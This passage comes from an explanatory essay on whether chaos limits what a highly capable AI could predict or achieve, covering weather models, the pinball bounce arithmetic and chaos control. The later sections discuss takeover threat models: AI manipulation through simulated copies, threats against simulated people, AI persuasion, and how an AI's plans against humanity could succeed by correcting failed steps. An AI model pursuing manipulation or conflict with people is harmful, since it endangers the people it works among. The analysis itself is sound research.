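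This is not a hard ceiling either. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on such data beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of forecast skill. Observations repeatedly correct the reconstruction towards the real atmosphere, so the record contains information that the physics-based model lacks. An AI model can use that information to forecast better than the model that helped produce its training data.

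Researchers can also avoid relying on a human-built physics model by training directly on observations, as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has done with GraphDOP. Aardvark Weather makes forecasts from raw observations but still used ERA5 in its training. Training on observations alone avoids the physics model's errors, but it leaves the instruments' errors and the gaps in their coverage. Those gaps are harder to fill without a model that relates one measurement to another.

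People also decide what to measure. Engineers put sensors on the aircraft parts they expect to matter, so a fault elsewhere appears in the data only if it affects one of those parts. Online video shows what people thought worth filming and uploading, so it includes many more weddings than landslides. A model trained on it would learn how often people film an event rather than how often the event occurs. As in Young's example of the setting with too few samples, more video of the same kind would help little with events that people rarely film.

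These choices affect which events the data cover more than what the data show about them. Someone who believes that heavy objects fall faster might write that down, and a model would learn the mistake from the text. If the same person films two balls falling, the video shows how they fell. Silver and Sutton suggest that AI agents could choose their own measurements, for example by operating a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory. Such an agent could look for evidence that no person had thought to collect, within the range of its instruments.

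## Whether chaos limits what a highly capable AI could do

Even with unlimited computing power and its own choice of measurements, an AI could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Some people conclude that chaos also limits what such an AI could achieve, including how much harm it could do. Whether they are right depends on how much the AI's plans would rely on long-range prediction.

### The argument for low ceilings

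Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would far outperform people at almost everything. They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. By superintelligence they mean a system with unlimited thinking power, memory and speed that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a system could not do much better than people at tic-tac-toe, because people already play it almost perfectly. It also could not do much better at a task so hard that nothing could do it well. Heninger and Johnson say that a task of this kind has a low ceiling, and they argue that chaos proves such tasks exist:

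1. No measurement is exact, and heat, quantum effects and outside influences add further small errors.
2. In a chaotic system these errors grow exponentially, so shrinking them at the start extends the forecast only a little.
3. An agent that cannot predict the results of its actions cannot plan around them, so extra intelligence becomes much less useful.

The claims about errors are well established. The claim about planning does not follow from them, and most of the replies concern it.

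Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But they note that even the statistics are hard to predict when they change unpredictably over time, or when the system can settle into several kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) illustrates the argument with a simplified pinball table. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each of radius R, with gaps of length L between them. Suppose the ball's path would pass a distance b from a disk's centre. It then hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. An error db in the path changes this angle by db/(R cos θ), and the rebound doubles the change. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error satisfies

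new error ≥ 2L/(R cos θ) × old error ≥ (2L/R) × old error

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the size of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so one path could hit the centre of a disk while the other misses the disk.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
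|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 50 nanometres | 8 |
| 10^−10 metres (an atom) | 12 |
| 10^−17 metres | 22 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 12 depends on several assumptions. The calculation ignores errors in the ball's direction when it arrives at a disk. If the ball bounces straight back and forth between two disks, including those errors raises the growth factor to about 6.9 and lowers the limit to 10 bounces. The calculation also treats the ball as a point. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm wide, which makes the disks effectively larger and the gaps smaller. The factor then falls to about 3, and the limit rises to about 17 bounces.

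Heninger also says that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but this is wrong for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of about 10^−17 metres over the time between bounces, which adds about 10 predictable bounces to the original 12. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure the movements of mirrors more finely than that, although vibration and heat would make such precision extremely hard to achieve on a pinball table.

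These corrections move the limit to somewhere between 10 and about 30 bounces, and no amount of intelligence would extend it to 100. That limit is still well above what ordinary equipment allows, since measurements from a camera accurate to 0.1 millimetres are enough to predict only about three bounces. Heninger agrees that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise machining might predict further than people can.

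### Scoring without predicting the ball

The calculation limits how long anyone can predict the motion of a ball that nobody touches, but it doesn't set the same limit on a player's score. Heninger points out that professional players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and then repeat the shot, avoiding the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. Heninger treats this as an example of working around a limit, but it also shows that players can keep scoring without predicting the chaotic motion.

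Suppose each aimed shot succeeds with probability p, and a miss loses the ball. The average number of successful shots per ball is p/(1 − p), which is 9 if p is 0.9, 99 if p is 0.99 and 999 if p is 0.999. Getting better at a predictable shot therefore keeps raising this average, however chaotic the rest of the table is.

Outside games, too, a capable agent can choose among plans, and it has good reason to prefer those that do not depend on unpredictable details. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it makes money reliably because it knows the odds. Knowing that something is chaotic can even help with planning. Elizabeth (2024) argues in *Applications of Chaos* that this knowledge rules out many approaches before people spend time on them.

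Some tasks, such as forecasting the weather in a particular town on a particular day three months from now, can't be done without predicting a chaotic system. The argument for a low ceiling holds for tasks like this, where the prediction is itself the goal or every good plan requires it.

### Controlling a chaotic system

An agent that can keep observing and acting may not need a long forecast. If a player could nudge the pinball after every bounce, they would only need to predict one bounce ahead, and over one bounce an error of 0.1 millimetres grows to only about 0.5 millimetres.

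Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a general method in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable cycles. If it started exactly on one, it would repeat that cycle forever. In practice it never stays on a cycle by itself, but it eventually passes close to each one. The controller chooses a cycle, waits until the system comes near it, and makes small adjustments to keep it there.

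The doubling rule from Lorenz's 1963 equations gives a simple example, because M stays at 2/3 if it starts exactly there. If e is the distance from 2/3 and the controller adds a small nudge u at each step, then

next e = −2e + u

Setting u = 2e returns M to 2/3 in one step. If the largest possible nudge is 0.01, the controller must wait until M comes within 0.005 of 2/3. M is that close about 1% of the time, so the wait averages about 100 steps.

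The controller does not need an exact measurement. If each reading of M is wrong by up to 0.001, the corrections can keep M within 0.002 of its target indefinitely, with no nudge larger than 0.006. A forecaster with the same sensor but no control would lose track of M after about nine steps.

When a system has several variables, the controller has to correct errors only in the directions in which they grow, and the Lorenz equations have only one such direction. Later in 1990, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano showed that the method also works on real objects by using it to steady the chaotic swaying of a thin metal ribbon in a magnetic field. Some unstable systems can be stabilised without any measurement. An upside-down pendulum 20 cm long will stay upright if its pivot moves up and down by 1 cm either side of its centre more than about 32 times per second.

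Because chaotic systems are sensitive to small changes, controlling them takes little force, but it requires precise or frequent measurements. Under the doubling rule, the effect of a nudge doubles at each step, so a nudge of 0.001 is enough to take M to any chosen value about ten steps later. But if the controller cannot make further corrections, hitting that value to within 0.01 requires knowing M now to within 0.00001. With frequent corrections, the measurements can be less precise, but the sensor must still supply at least one bit per step, the rule's entropy rate. If the controller loses contact with the system, the effects of its nudges become unpredictable within a few steps.

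These requirements matter far more in the atmosphere, where very many unstable motions happen at once. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions daily. Holding a ribbon steady is therefore weak evidence that anyone could steer a hurricane, though it does refute the general claim that a system can't be controlled if its long-term behaviour can't be predicted.

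### Being better than rivals

In many contests an agent only needs to do better than its opponents. Suppose slightly better predictions give one of two rivals a 52% chance of winning each contest. That is a small advantage if a single contest decides the outcome, but it adds up over many independent contests. The chance of winning more than half of them is about 62% for 100 contests, 89% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000.

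Arguments about the limits of prediction predate the AI Impacts essays. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala describes how Anderson and Lawrence argued that intelligence has limited benefits in a complex environment because looking further ahead takes exponentially more resources. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but points out that people are not necessarily close to them. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

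Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have proposed that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible on long-term goals. According to AI Impacts, they argue that detailed prediction helps with short-term goals, but that long-term goals depend on rules of thumb that extra intelligence hardly improves. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a chief executive with AI advisers might compete well with an AI that ran a company by itself.

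The Swedish data support this only weakly. AI Impacts notes that leaders may be chosen partly for other qualities, such as charisma, which would produce the same pattern. Good rules of thumb are also hard to find and apply. Although AI Impacts put forward the chaos argument, it still thinks it unlikely that people helped by narrow AI systems could compete effectively with a superintelligence, but it expects the gap to be smaller than many people assume.

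### Brains and persuasion

Chaos in the human brain could affect several arguments about advanced AI, according to AI Impacts. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, with errors growing by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. Researchers do not know how far this chaos affects the behaviour of a whole person.

| Argument about AI | How chaos could weaken it | What else would have to be true |
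|---|---|---|
| The computing power needed to simulate a brain puts an upper bound on the difficulty of human-level AI | A chaotic neuron may need simulating in far finer detail | The fine detail matters for ability, not just for exact behaviour |
| An AI could manipulate people by testing messages on simulated copies of them | A copy soon behaves differently from the original | Persuasion requires exact prediction |
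| An AI could threaten to torture simulated copies of someone | The copies may not be accurate | The threat works only with accurate copies |
| Agents that cannot communicate could cooperate by predicting each other (acausal trade) | Chaos may determine what an agent does | Agents cannot adopt policies that are easy to predict |

A simulated brain would stop matching the original within seconds. AI Impacts puts the limit at about a second, which may be slightly too short. If errors grow 2.7-fold every half second, an error of one part in a million takes about seven seconds to become large. Either way, nobody could use the copy to predict what the original will do next week.

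The copy could still be useful. A simulated mathematician whose thoughts differ from the original's could prove theorems, just as a weather model can produce realistic weather without matching the weather on any particular day. AI Impacts suggests that brains may need chaos for some of what they do, since evolution would otherwise probably have removed more of it. But chaos cannot reliably produce one particular useful result, because its details are unpredictable. If a brain benefits from the variety chaos provides, a computer could get similar variety from random numbers.

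The possibility that chaos changes a neuron's average behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a simple model of the neuron would then be wrong even on average. Simulating a brain could then take much more computing power, and estimates already range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second. But this would matter little for AI systems built in other ways, and today's systems gained their abilities without copying a brain.

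Persuasion does not seem to require exact prediction either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) cites a controlled study from 2025 in which the language model GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. GPT-4 only had to choose arguments that tend to work on people like its opponent, which it could do without simulating anyone's brain. Chaos may still make it hard to control someone precisely for years through one conversation, but an AI that talks to the same person every day can adjust what it says as it goes.

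### Elections and revolutions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists unpredictability as one of the limits on powerful AI. He argues that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today, which follows from the horizon formula. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. He doesn't estimate how many practical problems chaos limits in this way, and he still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

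A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that most of the obstacles Amodei listed are hard limits, because AI could put far more intellectual work into overcoming them than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Another cited the essay's point that the biggest advances in biotechnology came from a few general tools for measuring living things and changing them precisely. Such tools let a biologist change a cell without first predicting everything it will do.

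Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many important tasks have a high irreducible error and that people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *Prospect* reported in 2025 that they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as revolutions.

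On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they later gave examples of how hard social effects are to predict. AI companions and the harm done by overly flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. These examples show that people forecast such events badly, but a better forecaster with the same information might have predicted them.

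Poor human forecasts can have causes other than chaos. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put weather forecasters among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those without it. Shanteau attributed the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, so they can become very good at it even though the atmosphere is chaotic.

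*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives two examples of human limits that people might have mistaken for irreducible error. Accuracy at predicting protein shapes had levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI has proved theorems that people had worked on for years. Both examples show that a plateau in human performance is poor evidence that the remaining error is irreducible. They do not show that the irreducible error in election forecasts is small. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and axioms determine whether a proof is valid, but no information available to a forecaster today fully determines how people will vote next year.

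Forecasting contests provide more direct evidence. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute's trend line shows the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* expected this sooner, in about six months. It also reported that an AI came third, behind two people, in the most recent Metaculus Cup at the time, a contest with about 50 questions.

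Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast much better than people do, so an AI that only matched human forecasters would not refute them. Irreducible error also makes it hard to tell whether an AI is much better. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). If the available information puts an event's chance at 80%, the lowest possible average score is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. A forecaster whose probabilities are wrong by 10 percentage points averages 0.17, and one who is wrong by 5 points averages 0.1625. Halving the error improves the score by only about 4%, and over 50 independent questions of this kind the better forecaster would still get the worse score about one time in ten.

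A small improvement in the score can still be valuable. If a betting market puts the chance of an event at 70% and a trader knows it is 80%, the trader's expected return is 14% per bet. To support the claim that people are near the limit of prediction, someone would have to estimate that limit, which is difficult because nobody can run the same election twice.

### Whether an AI could be sure of winning

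Chaos is a strong objection to some stories about dangerous AI. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because some link in the chain would depend on unpredictable details.

Plans that allow corrections are much less fragile. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time. If the agent must commit to the whole plan in advance, it succeeds about 12% of the time. If it can see whether each step worked and try each one up to three times, it succeeds about 98% of the time, provided that failures are independent and do no lasting harm. An attack on people might not meet those conditions, since a failed first step could alert the defenders.

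Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* applies the chaos argument to a conflict between AI and humanity. It argues that humanity's responses to an attack would be chaotic, so no AI could predict each one and plan around it. On this view, the claim that a superintelligence would inevitably win contradicts science.

An AI does not normally need to know every human move in advance to win, though the argument is convincing against one that does. A person can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict which moves it will play. If one side has large enough advantages in speed, resources or weapons, many different responses from the other side lead to the same result. Chaos is a reason not to be certain of the outcome, but it does not show that an AI is unlikely to win. The defenders would face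 the same uncertainty about what the AI would do.
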